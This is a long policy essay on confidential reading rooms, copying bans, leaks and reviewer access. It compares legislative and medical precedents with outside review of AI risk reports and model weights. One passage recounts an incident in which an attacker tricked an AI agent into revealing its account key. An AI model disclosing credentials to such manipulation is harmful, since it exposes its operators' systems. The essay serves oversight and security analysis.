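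The Mueller case is the only one of the three in which members openly gave this as a reason for staying away, but later events suggest it was not their main reason. According to the Republicans, the department offered on 7 May to let the readers discuss the report among themselves, take their notes away and bring a second aide. The offer depended on Nadler postponing a vote to hold Barr in contempt of Congress. Nadler wanted every member of the Judiciary and Intelligence committees to have access, and went ahead with the vote the next day.

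In June the department agreed to show Mueller's most important files to all members of the House Judiciary Committee, not just its leaders, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Judiciary members still could not discuss what they saw with members of the Intelligence Committee, who had access to other material, according to Raw Story's *These three House members have access to all the secrets* (2019), which drew on Politico's reporting. Only three representatives sat on both committees. The Democrats agreed to this arrangement, so they were evidently willing to accept some limits on discussion in return for more documents and more readers.

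This makes sense if the main drawback of secrecy is that a reader can't use what she has learned. A leader who reads a troubling passage alone can do very little about it, but if the rest of her committee can read it too, they can discuss it and decide what to do next. None of the senators quoted in The Hill's survey gave secrecy as a reason for not reading the Iraq estimate, perhaps because a vote was coming and a senator can vote on the basis of a secret without revealing it.

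Some members of Congress would rather not know what restricted texts contain. In 1956 Leverett Saltonstall, a senator who helped to oversee the CIA, said there were subjects on which he would prefer not to have information. Intelligence Committee staff kept a sheet showing who had entered the secure room, and the committee's former counsel saw that some of the senators who complained loudest about the executive had not bothered to read the material.

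### What Congress gains from a few readers

Members of a legislature do not all need to read everything, because they already divide work among committees and a few careful readers can warn the rest. Bob Graham could not repeat what was in the Iraq estimate, but he could tell his colleagues that it was worth three hours of their time. Most of them ignored him, but that does not show a flaw in the reading room arrangement.

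This only works if other members trust the reader. When Lindsey Graham reported that nothing in the hidden parts of the Mueller report had changed his mind, Joyner wrote that he no longer trusted Graham's word. A report from a Republican and a Democrat who had read the same pages would have been much more persuasive. Similarly, in AI safety review, a joint assurance from a reviewer known to be friendly to the developer and one known to be critical should probably count for more than assurances from two friendly reviewers.

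The right to read also gives members something to bargain with. Nadler used a subpoena and the threat of contempt to expand an offer of access for 12 people to a whole committee. It's less clear that the TPP room gave members any leverage over USTR, since the agency would probably have briefed Congress anyway.

Access may also make officials more careful. A civil servant who knows that a hostile senator could open the file has a reason to record doubts in it, even if no senator has visited for months. The three cases contain no direct evidence of this, and the effect would presumably fade if officials could see from the log that nobody ever came.

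Finally, a room makes it harder for members to say later that nobody told them. During the debates for the 2008 presidential election, the moderator asked candidates whether they had read the Iraq estimate, and several senators admitted they had not. Voters learned that those senators had made a decision about war without reading it. But the room also helps the executive branch, which can say that Congress had every opportunity to look. USTR listed full access to the TPP text among its achievements without saying how many members had used it.

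Publishing the number of visits and the hours spent reading would make such a claim easier to judge. The figures need not identify readers or show which pages interested them. The German government published such a count for the TTIP room in the US embassy, and an AI developer could do the same for its reading room.

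## What a ban on copying protects, and what it cannot

When a developer lets an outsider read a risk report, a reading room mostly prevents the visitor from photographing the pages, thieves from stealing the file from the visitor's computers, and colleagues from forwarding it to people who should not have it. It also discourages the visitor from leaking the report on purpose, but it does almost nothing to stop them from remembering the interesting parts.

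### Copying in bulk

The ban on devices matters most here. A visitor with a hidden phone who photographed a page every five seconds could copy Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 in about a quarter of an hour. Writing by hand at 20 words a minute, the visitor could copy 2,400 words in two hours, the longest slot in the European Parliament's TTIP room. At 300 words a page, the whole report would take about 23 such visits, which would give a supervisor plenty of time to notice.

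The difference is far greater for model weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. The 2,400 handwritten words come to about 14 kilobytes, so copying the weights by hand at that rate would take around 70 million visits. Nobody can take the weights out without a storage device or a network connection, and the holder can keep both out of the room.

| Material | Length | Time to copy by hand |
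|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | about 70 million two-hour visits |
| A 186-page risk report | about 56,000 words | about 23 two-hour visits |
| One page on how a safeguard works | 300 words | 15 minutes |
| A training method or a compute figure | 10 words | 30 seconds |

A copying ban protects long material whose value lies in its detail, but it does little to protect a short secret, even one in a long document. A thief can't run a model with a thousandth of its weights, while a rival may need only one page of a risk report. The Council's rule that notes must not amount to a copy has the same weakness, because a reader can note down just the one important sentence.

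### Theft from the reviewer

Nobody can steal a copy from reviewers who never have one. The two incidents that METR (2026) described in August show how easily a careful organisation can leave a gap in its security.

In March, one of METR's researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the app that controlled them, building it by prompting an AI, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, got an agent to reveal its key to METR's account with a model developer, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft. METR was also accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages, because its evaluations produce both.

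The attackers in May seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. METR meant the database to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but somebody had included some sensitive data by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had briefly tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had worked out how to exploit it.

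I think the misplaced data is the best argument here for keeping documents on site. METR keeps its most sensitive information behind internal barriers, but these don't protect data that people forget to put behind them. METR took the faulty service offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. A developer that had lent METR a document could not have known about any of this at the time.

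The incidents don't support keeping everything on site, though. The data at risk in May included transcripts of what models had done in tests, which evaluators need to search and analyse with their own software. Both incidents were also near-misses, so they are evidence of weak points, not of losses.

A document can also leak from its holder, and a reading room does nothing to improve the holder's own security. In 2025 US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the data centres where the company trains its models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives this case as an example.

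Hurel and colleagues also warn about access that continues after a review ends. A reading room largely avoids this because the reader hands the document back at the end of each visit. A reviewer with a copy has to remember to delete it, including from backups and old laptops, and the developer can't easily check that this was done.

### Casual forwarding

Many people who spread a confidential document mean no harm. Until July 2015, the European Commission sent its reports on the TTIP talks to EU governments electronically. According to The Independent's *TTIP controversy*, it then complained that the reports had ended up in the databases of national parliaments, where hundreds of people could open them without any control. Whoever put them there probably saw it as an ordinary part of their job.

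That summer Correctiv published about 100 TTIP documents. Malmström, the trade commissioner, responded by making the detailed report on the tenth negotiating round available only in a reading room in Brussels. This should have ended the forwarding, since readers no longer had a file to send.

But in October Correctiv published a nine-page official report on the same round, which *TTIP-Leak* (Orosz, 2015) described as the Commission's. However, the original was in German and covered a discussion among member states, including their reaction to the earlier leaks, so it may have been a German official's minutes. If so, the room protected the document inside it, but much of the same information got out through another document that nobody had locked up.

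An AI reviewer would create similar documents. She might email a colleague about a surprising result or include it in a draft of her findings. These working papers would be stored on her own organisation's computers. If the developer bans copying but ignores them, a thief has a fairly obvious way to learn a good deal about the restricted material.

### Deliberate leaks

A supervisor can stop a reader from taking photographs, but the other safeguards against deliberate leaks work mainly by making leakers afraid of being caught. If a TTIP chapter leaked, investigators could check the register in each national room and start with the people who had opened it. The register would be much less useful for a chapter that dozens of people had read.

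Marks on the copies can narrow the search for the source of a leak. In the national rooms, every document had a watermark naming the country but not the reader. The Council of the European Union expected a country to investigate any leak that others had traced to it, so a government might have to look for the culprit among its own ministers and officials.

Hidden marks are harder for a leaker to remove. If the holder chooses five words in a document and spells each either correctly or wrongly, there are 32 possible versions, enough to give each of the 28 EU capitals a different one. Ten words would give 1,024. When a copy leaks, the pattern of mistakes shows which version it came from. The method fails if the leaker corrects the spelling, and two people can find the marks by comparing their copies. The marks also identify only the copy, so if everyone in a room reads the same paper file,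 the holder needs the register to trace the leak to a person. A developer using screens could avoid this by producing a slightly different version for every visit.

A ban on copying does not stop people from leaking by talking. Research cited in *Leaking, leak prevention, and decoupling in public administrations* (Patz, 2017) suggests that most leaks are oral.

Leakers may also doubt that anyone will punish them. Patz found only 11 cases in which the European Commission had disciplined staff for leaking between 2006 and 2015. In 2012 the commissioners discussed leaks at seven of their weekly meetings, but the Commission punished just one person that year. About half of the 11 cases also involved another offence, such as taking money for the information.

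Patz argues that public bodies face demands for both secrecy and openness, so their leaders complain about leaks but do little to stop them. Some leaders also expect to leak things themselves. The figures may understate how seriously the Commission took leaks, because an investigation can fail to find the leaker, and managers can quietly stop sending documents to someone they suspect.

I expect AI developers to pursue leaks more seriously, since they have less reason to tolerate them. A professional reviewer also has more to lose than most officials. METR, for example, depends on several developers for access, and it could lose the trust of all of them if a single leak were traced to its staff.

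### The Greenpeace leak

On 2 May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands (2016) published 248 pages of TTIP documents. These included 13 of the 17 chapters thought to exist as consolidated texts, and the public could see the American position on those chapters for the first time. The release also included the "Tactical State of Play", an internal EU paper on where the two sides disagreed.

The texts were genuine. *Just a misunderstanding?* (Riegert, 2016) reports that a team from two German broadcasters and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung compared them with existing documents, and that the EU's chief negotiator, Ignacio Garcia Bercero, confirmed the contents. Some were older than people first thought. *What the TTIP Leaks Mean for the On–going Negotiations and Future Agreement?* (Alemanno, 2016) notes that the chapter on regulatory cooperation seemed to date from as early as mid-2015.

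Greenpeace believed that somebody had marked the documents so that each copy could be identified, so it retyped them all to protect its source. Greenpeace Netherlands explained in *About TTIP Leaks* that it had also corrected obvious spelling and grammar mistakes, removed other suspicious features of the text and formatting, and kept the originals to itself. If the typing errors Kipping saw in the Berlin room were deliberate, these corrections would have removed them.

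More subtle marks might have survived. If one copy has "however" where another has "but", a typist who corrects "teh" will probably leave either word as it is. The negotiators could not safely vary the wording of a draft treaty, because a lawyer might read something into the difference. An AI developer could do it more easily in the ordinary prose of a risk report.

It is unclear whether the documents came from a reading room, and Greenpeace will not disclose their origin. Garcia Bercero promised an investigation and said that only the negotiators, a few officials and a small group of lawmakers in Europe and the US Congress had access.

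Somebody almost certainly took or copied whole documents to give Greenpeace the 248 pages, rather than working from a reader's handwritten notes. Copying that much by hand would have taken about 31 two-hour visits at 300 words a page, and the documents Greenpeace received still had their suspected marks.

The "Tactical State of Play" points to a European source, at least for that paper, because the US would not normally have had the EU's private assessment of the talks. The national reading rooms held the Commission's tactical notes as well as the consolidated texts, so the leaked collection is close to what a visitor could have read there. But the Commission's reading room in Brussels held the same kinds of document, and the officials who wrote and circulated them also had copies.

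If the documents did pass through a national reading room, a member of staff seems a more likely source of the leak than a visitor, because staff handled them without supervision. Each text went over an encrypted system to a contact point in the capital and then to the ministry with the reading room, where a security officer could print it. The Commission opened rooms in 28 capitals, which made it easier for legislators to read the texts but also created many more places from which they could leak. A developer with one room in its own offices would not have this problem.

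The leak shows that the rules for readers were not enough to keep the text secret, since other people also held the documents in several other places. It doesn't show whether the rules worked on the readers themselves.

The US apparently did not carry out its threat to withdraw the texts from the national rooms. Ten weeks later, EPRS's *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (2016) described the rooms as still in use. Perhaps the US could not tell which country to blame, or thought that closing the rooms would reduce support for the agreement more than the leak had. Either way, future readers had less reason to believe the threat.

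Sven Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament, had read documents in the Parliament's room but could not talk about them. He was pleased, and told Riegert that the reporters had "removed the muzzles".

### What a reader remembers

A supervisor cannot stop a visitor from remembering what she has read, even if she leaves with no papers and no phone. A rival might find even an eleven-word sentence very useful, such as "they trained it on twice as much computing power as expected."

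Readers could remember many of the things developers most want to hide, even without copying them. METR's most sensitive category covers information about model architecture, training methods, release dates and problems inside the company. A release date is short enough to remember easily. Anthropic gave commercial reasons for most of its redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, and a reading room would have done little to protect any passage that a competitor could use in summary.

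It is less clear how well a ban on copying protects training methods. Hurel and colleagues distinguish stealing a model from "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about the developer's process to build a similar model. A complete recipe might include hundreds of settings and a long description of the data, which no reader could memorise. But a rival laboratory may not need all of it. If its researchers already know of five promising methods, learning which one worked could save them months, and they can work out the details themselves.

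This suggests that the danger from what visitors remember depends on who eventually gets the information. A ten-word hint about training could be very useful to a competitor's chief scientist but useless to a member of the public. Likewise, a hint about dangerous biology is more useful to a trained scientist than to a beginner. A developer should therefore probably worry more about where visitors used to work and might work next than about how many there are.

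The copying ban makes it harder for readers to prove what they remember. A rival does not need proof, because it can test a training method and see whether it works, but a newspaper will be more cautious about a reader's recollection than about a document. The ban therefore gives weak protection against competitors and stronger protection against a reviewer who wants to show the public that something is wrong.

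Some short secrets lose their value with time. A release date is no use to competitors once the model is out, so a developer could let reviewers see it a little later. For other short secrets, the developer must either leave the information out, which may weaken the review, or trust reviewers not to repeat it.

### SCIFs for AI audits

In 2024, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed holding AI audits in SCIFs, secure rooms like those where members of Congress read intelligence. Volkov and Ladish worked at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and Schroeder de Witt at the University of Oxford.

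In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online. In January 2024, a model with 70 billion parameters leaked from the French company Mistral, apparently through an employee of another company that Mistral had given it to. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

Developers could respond to such leaks by letting auditors only send questions to a model and see its answers. Volkov and colleagues thought this would make audits too shallow. An auditor who can't look inside a model is more likely to miss hidden flaws, and some research on how models work is almost impossible without the weights. Volkov's team wanted to let auditors see everything, but only in a guarded room, with no paper or storage devices allowed in or out. They also suggested a milder option, in which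 auditors would connect to the developer's systems through special laptops with no USB ports and no way to print. Such a laptop limits the auditor to what a person can read on a screen and type.

The copying calculation strongly suggests that a ban on copying can protect model weights. An auditor could use the weights in the reading room for weeks without being able to leave with the model, as long as the holder controlled every device and connection.

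The calculation gives much less support to the idea that a SCIF makes it safe to show an auditor everything. Volkov and colleagues wrote that the design makes it hard to get any data out. That is true of a terabyte, but an auditor can memorize ten words and leave with them. Full access could make this problem worse, because an auditor who can study the model's architecture and training will learn more secrets short enough to remember than one who can only ask the model questions.

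Volkov and colleagues' two examples of leaks also involved companies that handed over the whole model. They acknowledged that neither leak came from an audit, and that the Mistral model had gone to business partners for developing products. The examples are good evidence against letting outsiders take the weights away, but they don't show that an auditor needs a room with armed guards and soundproof walls. A locked-down computer in an ordinary office might be enough to stop the copying.

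The expensive features of a SCIF mainly protect against people outside listening in or picking up electronic signals. They may be worth paying for if a foreign intelligence service is after the weights. For a risk report, a phone locker and a staff member in the room would prevent most copying at a small fraction of the cost.

Volkov and colleagues left the costs and the effect on auditors' productivity for later work. They asked whether working in a SCIF would reduce productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten, but did not try to answer.

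## How limits on time, notes and devices affect analysis

Volkov and colleagues asked how much slower an auditor would work in a secure room. A partial answer comes from medicine, where researchers spent about 1,000 hours reading confidential trial records on a screen that blocked printing and got through a third of them.

### What a reader has to do besides read

Reading a document once from beginning to end is rarely enough to judge it. The table lists six other tasks, each with an example from the review of an AI risk report and the reading-room rules that hinder it.

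| Task | Example | Rules that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Finding every mention of one safety test | Paper copies only; a screen with no search function |
| Comparing versions | Checking whether a warning in the last report has gone | One document at a time; no papers from outside |
| Recalculating | Working out a speed-up from the figures behind it | No computer; no way to move figures into a spreadsheet |
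| Asking a specialist | Asking a biologist whether a test was hard enough | No guests; no discussion of the text outside the room |
| Returning later | Rereading a passage after the developer disputes a finding | A limit on visits; a date when access ends |
| Keeping a record | Showing which passage supports a finding | No notes; notes that the holder keeps |

A reader without a computer can work out a ratio from two figures with a pencil, but searching by hand is much slower than searching by computer. Skimming the 186 pages of Anthropic's August 2026 report for a single term, at 20 seconds a page, would take about an hour, and the reader would probably miss a few mentions.

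The tasks also depend on one another. A specialist's answer often sends the reader back to the document, so phoning a biologist helps little if the reader can't return to the room. A second visit is less useful if the reader had to give up her notes after the first, because she has to find everything again.

### A drug trial with 77,000 pages of records

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on teenagers with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran the trial in the 1990s at 12 psychiatric centres in the US and Canada. It randomly assigned 275 patients to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues reported in a psychiatry journal that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

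The Study 329 article had critics from early on. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The next year, researchers called on drug companies to correct trials they had misreported, and encouraged outsiders to do it if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329, saying the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not misleading.

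*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) therefore reanalysed the trial. Besides the published article, it had two main sources on how the patients had fared.

GSK's clinical study report was its full internal account of the trial. The company had already put the report on its public website, along with appendices that listed each patient's side effects, so the team could copy it freely.

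The case report forms were the original records on each patient, about 77,000 pages. GSK did not publish them, but after some negotiation it gave the team view-only access through a remote desktop, with identifying details removed. A remote desktop is a window on the reader's own screen that shows files held on a computer elsewhere. Unlike visitors to a supervised reading room, the team could work from home with no guard watching, but they could not print the forms.

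### Reading through a periscope

The team called the remote desktop "the periscope". Jureidini and Nardo (2014), in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, complained that they had to enter several passwords repeatedly and could use only the software supplied inside the window.

That software did include a standard statistics program, so the team could redo the analysis of whether the drug worked. They found the single window very cramped, because they needed several spreadsheets open at once and had to copy and cross-check a lot between them, but they finished the analysis.

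Paroxetine was no better than the placebo on any outcome that the company had specified in the trial's protocol, its written plan. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The protocol defined a difference of 4 points as large enough to matter to patients.

The team's calculations agreed with those in the company's internal report. The dispute was about which outcomes should count, because the only favourable results in the 2001 article came from four measures that the protocol did not mention. A careful reader could have noticed this without a computer by comparing the protocol with the article.

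According to the internal report, the company added the four measures in a separate plan about two months before it learned which patients had taken which drug. That would make the choice look much less suspicious. The researchers repeatedly asked GSK for evidence from the time that this plan existed, but never received any.

The case report forms were harder to use. The reader could see only one page at a time, and could not write comments in the margin or sort the side effects into groups. In effect only one person could do the work, with a colleague to help on ambiguous cases. The team chose to read the forms of 93 patients, of whom 85 had withdrawn from the trial and the other eight were known to have become suicidal.

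If the forms were of average length, these 93 came to about 26,000 pages, and the reader spent about 2.3 minutes on each page, compared with the 24 seconds that Kipping had in Berlin. At the reader's pace, all 275 patients' forms would take nearly 3,000 hours to read, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

It's unclear how much of this time the team lost by working on a screen. Nobody timed the same job with printed pages, and 26,000 pages of medical records would take a long time to read in any format. The patients who withdrew early may also have had shorter forms than the rest, in which case the true pace was slower. So the study doesn't show whether view-only access reduces a reader's productivity by 20% or by half. But a competent and very determined team gave up on two-thirds of the evidence, and they blamed the system and missing pages.

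### What the published article had left out

The harms in the internal documents were much worse than those in the article.

| Source | Side effects with paroxetine | Paroxetine patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The 2001 article | 265 | 5 |
| The company's internal report | 338 | 7 |
| The team's recount from the internal report | 481 | 11 |
| Added from the case report forms | 23 | not counted separately |

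The recount found suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in only two patients on the placebo, one of them a doubtful case.

The article gave lower figures partly because it left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients. It also combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group and so hid the difference between the drug and the placebo. The company's coding system had filed suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability", a phrase readers could easily overlook.

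Some of the increase comes from choices Le Noury and colleagues made. They counted side effects that appeared while patients were coming off the drug, 47 of them in the paroxetine group, and the company seems to have left many of these out. They also acknowledged that someone else might classify a few of the suicidal cases differently. But even the company's own count was well above the published one.

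Most of the new information came from the internal report. Reading the case forms took 1,000 hours and revealed another 23 side effects for paroxetine, 17 for imipramine and 10 for the placebo, or about one for every 20 hours. This suggests that an AI developer should show a reviewer the full internal report before the raw records.

However, the recount depended on the team being able to copy the internal report. An assistant typed the doctors' original descriptions of side effects into spreadsheets, and the researchers classified them before anyone added the names of the drugs. This kept them from unintentionally judging paroxetine more harshly. A reader limited to pencil notes and a two-hour slot could not have done the same with hundreds of entries.

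The case forms also let the team check how complete the company's internal report was, which nobody outside the company could otherwise have known. The report had missed 14% of the side effects recorded for the paroxetine patients whose forms the team read. That figure may not hold for the other patients, because the team deliberately picked those who dropped out or became suicidal.

### One reader and no second opinion

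The screen's most serious effect may have been on how much others could trust the result. Some of the researchers had obvious reasons to be hard on GSK. David Healy had been an expert witness for people suing the company over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse GSK's documents for a class action about Study 329.

The usual way to check whether side effects were classified fairly is to have several people classify the same records separately and measure how often they agree. The team said the remote desktop gave them no way to prepare sets of records for this. Two reviewers agreed about the cases they both looked at, but the team published no measure of how closely. By making a second reading so difficult, GSK made it harder for its critics to show they had been fair, which didn't obviously help the company either.

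GSK's chief medical officer, Shannon (2014), replied to the earlier complaint in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface*. Shannon was sorry that the team had had difficulty and explained that the company had opened the system to encourage further research. Hughes, setting out GSK's perspective, wrote that blocking downloads helped to protect patients' privacy and to make sure that researchers used the data only for the agreed purpose. Researchers could still download the results of their analyses.

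Privacy is a strong reason to keep the forms on GSK's system, because they are records of suicidal teenagers, even with the names removed. But it doesn't explain why a reader couldn't open two pages side by side, write notes on them or sort them, since all of that could have been done without the forms leaving the system.

GSK now sets a time limit too, allowing access for only 12 months (GSK, 2025). One person reading at the old pace would have to work 57 hours a week, every week of the year, to finish all the forms from Study 329.

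A reviewer may also need to defend a finding long after access has ended. The journal attached a formal expression of concern to the 2001 article only in 2025, ten years after the reanalysis and after a critic had sued its publisher. A judge later dismissed the suit, according to the headline of Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*. Le Noury and colleagues were well placed to defend their work over such a long period because they had published their data tables, program code and a record of which document supported each part of their paper.

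### The medicines agency's screen-only plan

While the team was working on Study 329, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, was deciding how to let outsiders see the trial reports that companies send it. BioWorld's *Critics hit out at EMA on data transparency U-turn* says the agency's draft policy of June 2013 had promised that people could download them. Two drug companies, AbbVie and InterMune, went to court over the plan. *EMA Adopts Changes to Trials Transparency Policy, October 2014 Start Date Predicted* (Gaffney, 2014) notes that they later withdrew, reportedly in return for changes.

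The new draft appeared in May 2014. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Terms of Use* (2014), a reader could see the reports in "view-on-screen-only" mode but could not download, save, edit, photograph, print or share them. The TTIP rooms had similar rules, but here anyone could register and read for as long as they liked.

IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of drugs, said that view-only access would make scientific analysis "absolutely impossible". Its *Just look, but don’t touch* (2014) explained that staff often work through several thousand pages for one assessment. They need to annotate and save what they read, pool results from different trials, run statistics on them and share them with colleagues. In a comment for the British Medical Journal, they argued that "data we cannot work with are still hidden".

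The Study 329 team published an analysis of records it had seen only on a screen, so "impossible" was a little strong. But GSK had given that team a statistics program, while the agency offered only its own viewer. Under the agency's terms, a researcher would have had to copy every figure by hand before calculating anything, and sharing those figures might have broken the rule against distributing the information.

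In a reply to its critics, the European Medicines Agency (2014) defended its draft as a compromise and pointed out that no law required it to publish documents companies had submitted. Some of those it consulted had warned that competitors outside the EU would exploit the data, and that companies might move their research elsewhere. But the agency also said that its latest consultation had raised concerns about the screen-only rule, and its director promised to look for something more convenient.

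Days later, on 12 June 2014, the European Medicines Agency's board agreed to let people download, save and print the reports for academic and other non-commercial research (European Medicines Agency, 2014). The European Ombudsman (2014) welcomed this but remained concerned about the legal conditions on using the data and how much the agency would redact.

The European Medicines Agency's *policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products for human use* (2019) lets anyone who registers read the reports on screen. Researchers who want to download them must also give their name, date of birth, passport or identity card number and, if they belong to an organisation, their position there. Both groups promise not to use the reports to get a drug approved, and every report has a watermark as a reminder.

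The agency stopped trying to prevent serious researchers from copying and instead made sure it knew who they were. This deals quite well with the companies' main fear, that a rival would use a downloaded report to seek approval for its own drug. The rival would have to show the report to a regulator, and the original company might then find out.

An AI developer would have more trouble relying on such a promise, because a competitor that learned a training method from a risk report could use it privately and the developer might never know. The agency also publishes reports only after it has decided on a drug or the company has withdrawn its application, and it does not regard most of their contents as commercially confidential. AI developers would regard much of what they redact as confidential.

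### A vaccine contract in a reading room

More time or freer note-taking helps little if the holder has removed the important passages. In January 2021 the European Commission was under pressure to show members of the European Parliament the six COVID-19 vaccine contracts it had signed. Only the German company CureVac had agreed to let members read its contract, which covered 405 million doses. The other contracts would follow if the companies consented, according to the European Parliament's *COVID-19 vaccines*.

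On 12 January several members went to a reading room to see the CureVac contract. Pascal Canfin, who chaired the Parliament's environment committee, told journalists that he came out "with more questions than answers". Agence Europe's *Limited access to contract with CureVac raises “more questions than it answers”* (2021) reported that the price, the places of production and two of the seven paragraphs on legal liability were missing. Canfin also couldn't tell from the delivery calendar whether there would be short-term shortages.

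Canfin would not have learned the price even with a week in the room. A contract expert might have explained what the five visible paragraphs on liability implied, but could only have guessed at the two hidden ones.

The members had at least been able to question the EU's head of negotiations, Sandra Gallina, on the same day, but before they read the contract. The hearing would probably have been more useful afterwards, when they knew which passages were missing and which they hadn't understood. A developer could easily avoid this mistake by making its staff available after a reviewer's first reading.

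de Jonge (2023), in a thesis on how the Parliament oversaw the vaccine purchases, found that the members who saw the contract could not share what they had learned with the rest of the Parliament or with the public. This made the access less valuable, and much of the Parliament's scrutiny ended up being about secrecy and not about the vaccines.

The restrictions on reading ended within a week, when the Commission put the contract online. The Left, a group of left-wing members, claimed credit for forcing it to do so on its page *EU vaccine contracts must be made public*. De Jonge cites an estimate that the Commission had redacted 24% of the published text, the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2021). Agence Europe's *Vaccines, online publication of CureVac contract does not meet MEPs’ demands* (2021) shows that members remained unhappy, though they could now search the text,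 show it to a lawyer and return to it whenever they liked.

The Commission replied that it had promised the companies confidentiality, and that disclosing sensitive business information would weaken the EU in ongoing negotiations. It repeated the second point in a debate in the European Parliament (2021) that September. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a price from the next supplier, but a much weaker one for keeping the rest of the contract in a guarded room, since the Commission published a redacted text a few days later. Perhaps CureVac agreed to the reading room first and to publication only after more persuasion.

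Some members and private individuals sued for fuller access. In July 2024, more than three years after Canfin's visit, the EU's General Court partly annulled the Commission's decisions (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024).

### Limits that a holder can relax

A developer can remove many of these obstacles without letting a document leave the building.

More time is probably the easiest concession to make for readers of a risk report. At the pace of the Study 329 reader, 186 pages would take about seven hours, or four visits of two hours each. Technical arguments may take longer to read than medical forms, but even tripling the time would bring the total to only 21 hours. The extra time adds little risk, since a reader could memorise a short secret in the first hour.

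The main burden is supervision. If a staff member has to be present throughout, 21 hours is easy to cover, but 1,000 hours would occupy that person for about six months. A developer that wanted outsiders to read a large collection of test transcripts would need a way to supervise them that takes less staff time.

Return visits carry little extra risk for the same reason. The holder can check the reader's identity each time and put the document away afterwards, so the reader never has permanent access. The most important visit may be the one after the reviewer has drafted her findings and the developer has objected to them. If access ends before then, she has to argue from memory against people who still have the text. The holder should also keep the version she read, because she can't use a revised file to check what the old one said.

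Notes are safer for the document holder if they stay on site. A reader can then write as much as she likes, including figures and whole sentences, without any of it leaving the room on paper. Boxer's objection to the TPP room would still apply if the holder could read the notes. A developer could prevent this by giving the reviewer a locker and letting her, or someone both sides trust, keep the only key.

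A second expert adds more risk than the other concessions, because one more person will remember what is in the document. The holder can limit this risk by asking the second expert to promise the same confidentiality and by showing a specialist only the relevant part. A biologist checking a test about pathogens doesn't need to see how much computing power the company used. If the two experts write their judgements separately before they talk, they can report how often they agreed, which the Study 329 team could not do.

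Reviewers need a computer to search, compare and sort documents, but the holder can supply one with no network connection, so searching lets no data out of the room.

The hardest thing to provide is a record that other people can check. A reviewer who takes no copies away cannot show the public the passage behind a finding, but she can write down where it is. Le Noury and colleagues did this for the suicidal patients they counted, citing where the key details appeared in the company's report. A list of page numbers from a secret risk report would reveal almost nothing to a competitor, but a second reviewer or a regulator who later gained access could use it to check the finding in an afternoon.

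## Who chooses the documents and who watches the readers

A list of page numbers helps a second reviewer only if the first reviewer saw the right documents and the holder still has the same pages. Longer hours and better notes don't guarantee either condition, because the holder decides which documents go into the room and can remove them later. The holder usually runs the room too, so it can often see what a reader looks for.

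The US Senate Intelligence Committee had trouble with both the choice of documents and the monitoring of readers when its staff spent years in a CIA building reading about the agency's treatment of its prisoners.

### The Senate's reading room at the CIA

In December 2007 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some of its first harsh interrogations. According to *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, a speech to the Senate (Feinstein, 2014), the CIA's director then offered the agency's written cables as a substitute. Two committee staffers spent many months of nights and weekends reading them and found that the interrogations had been far harsher than the CIA had admitted. In March 2009 the committee, which Feinstein by then chaired, voted 14 to 1 for a full review.

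The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the CIA's new director, offered instead to show them at a secure site in northern Virginia. The CIA would supply a stand-alone computer network with a separate drive for the committee's work, which no one at the agency except its technicians could enter. Committee staff had much more freedom than readers of the TTIP texts, since they could search the files, print them and save copies inside the building.

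Before putting anything on the network, the CIA hired contractors to read each of the 6.2 million pages several times, looking for material that was irrelevant or that the president might want to withhold as privileged. The pages arrived with no index and in no order. Staff asked for a search tool, and when they found an important document, they often printed it or saved a second copy.

In May 2010, Senate Intelligence Committee staff noticed that some documents had disappeared from the system. CIA personnel first denied removing anything, then blamed technical contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. Senator Feinstein said that roughly 870 documents or pages were removed in February and another 50 in May.

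The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) gives a similar total of 926, but puts all the removals in May. It explains that the CIA had released the documents by mistake before screening them for privilege, and that it returned most of them after the White House reviewed them and kept the rest. This may well be true, but the committee learned of the removals only because its staff noticed the gap, and a reader in the room can't easily tell whether documents were removed to correct a mistake or to hide something.

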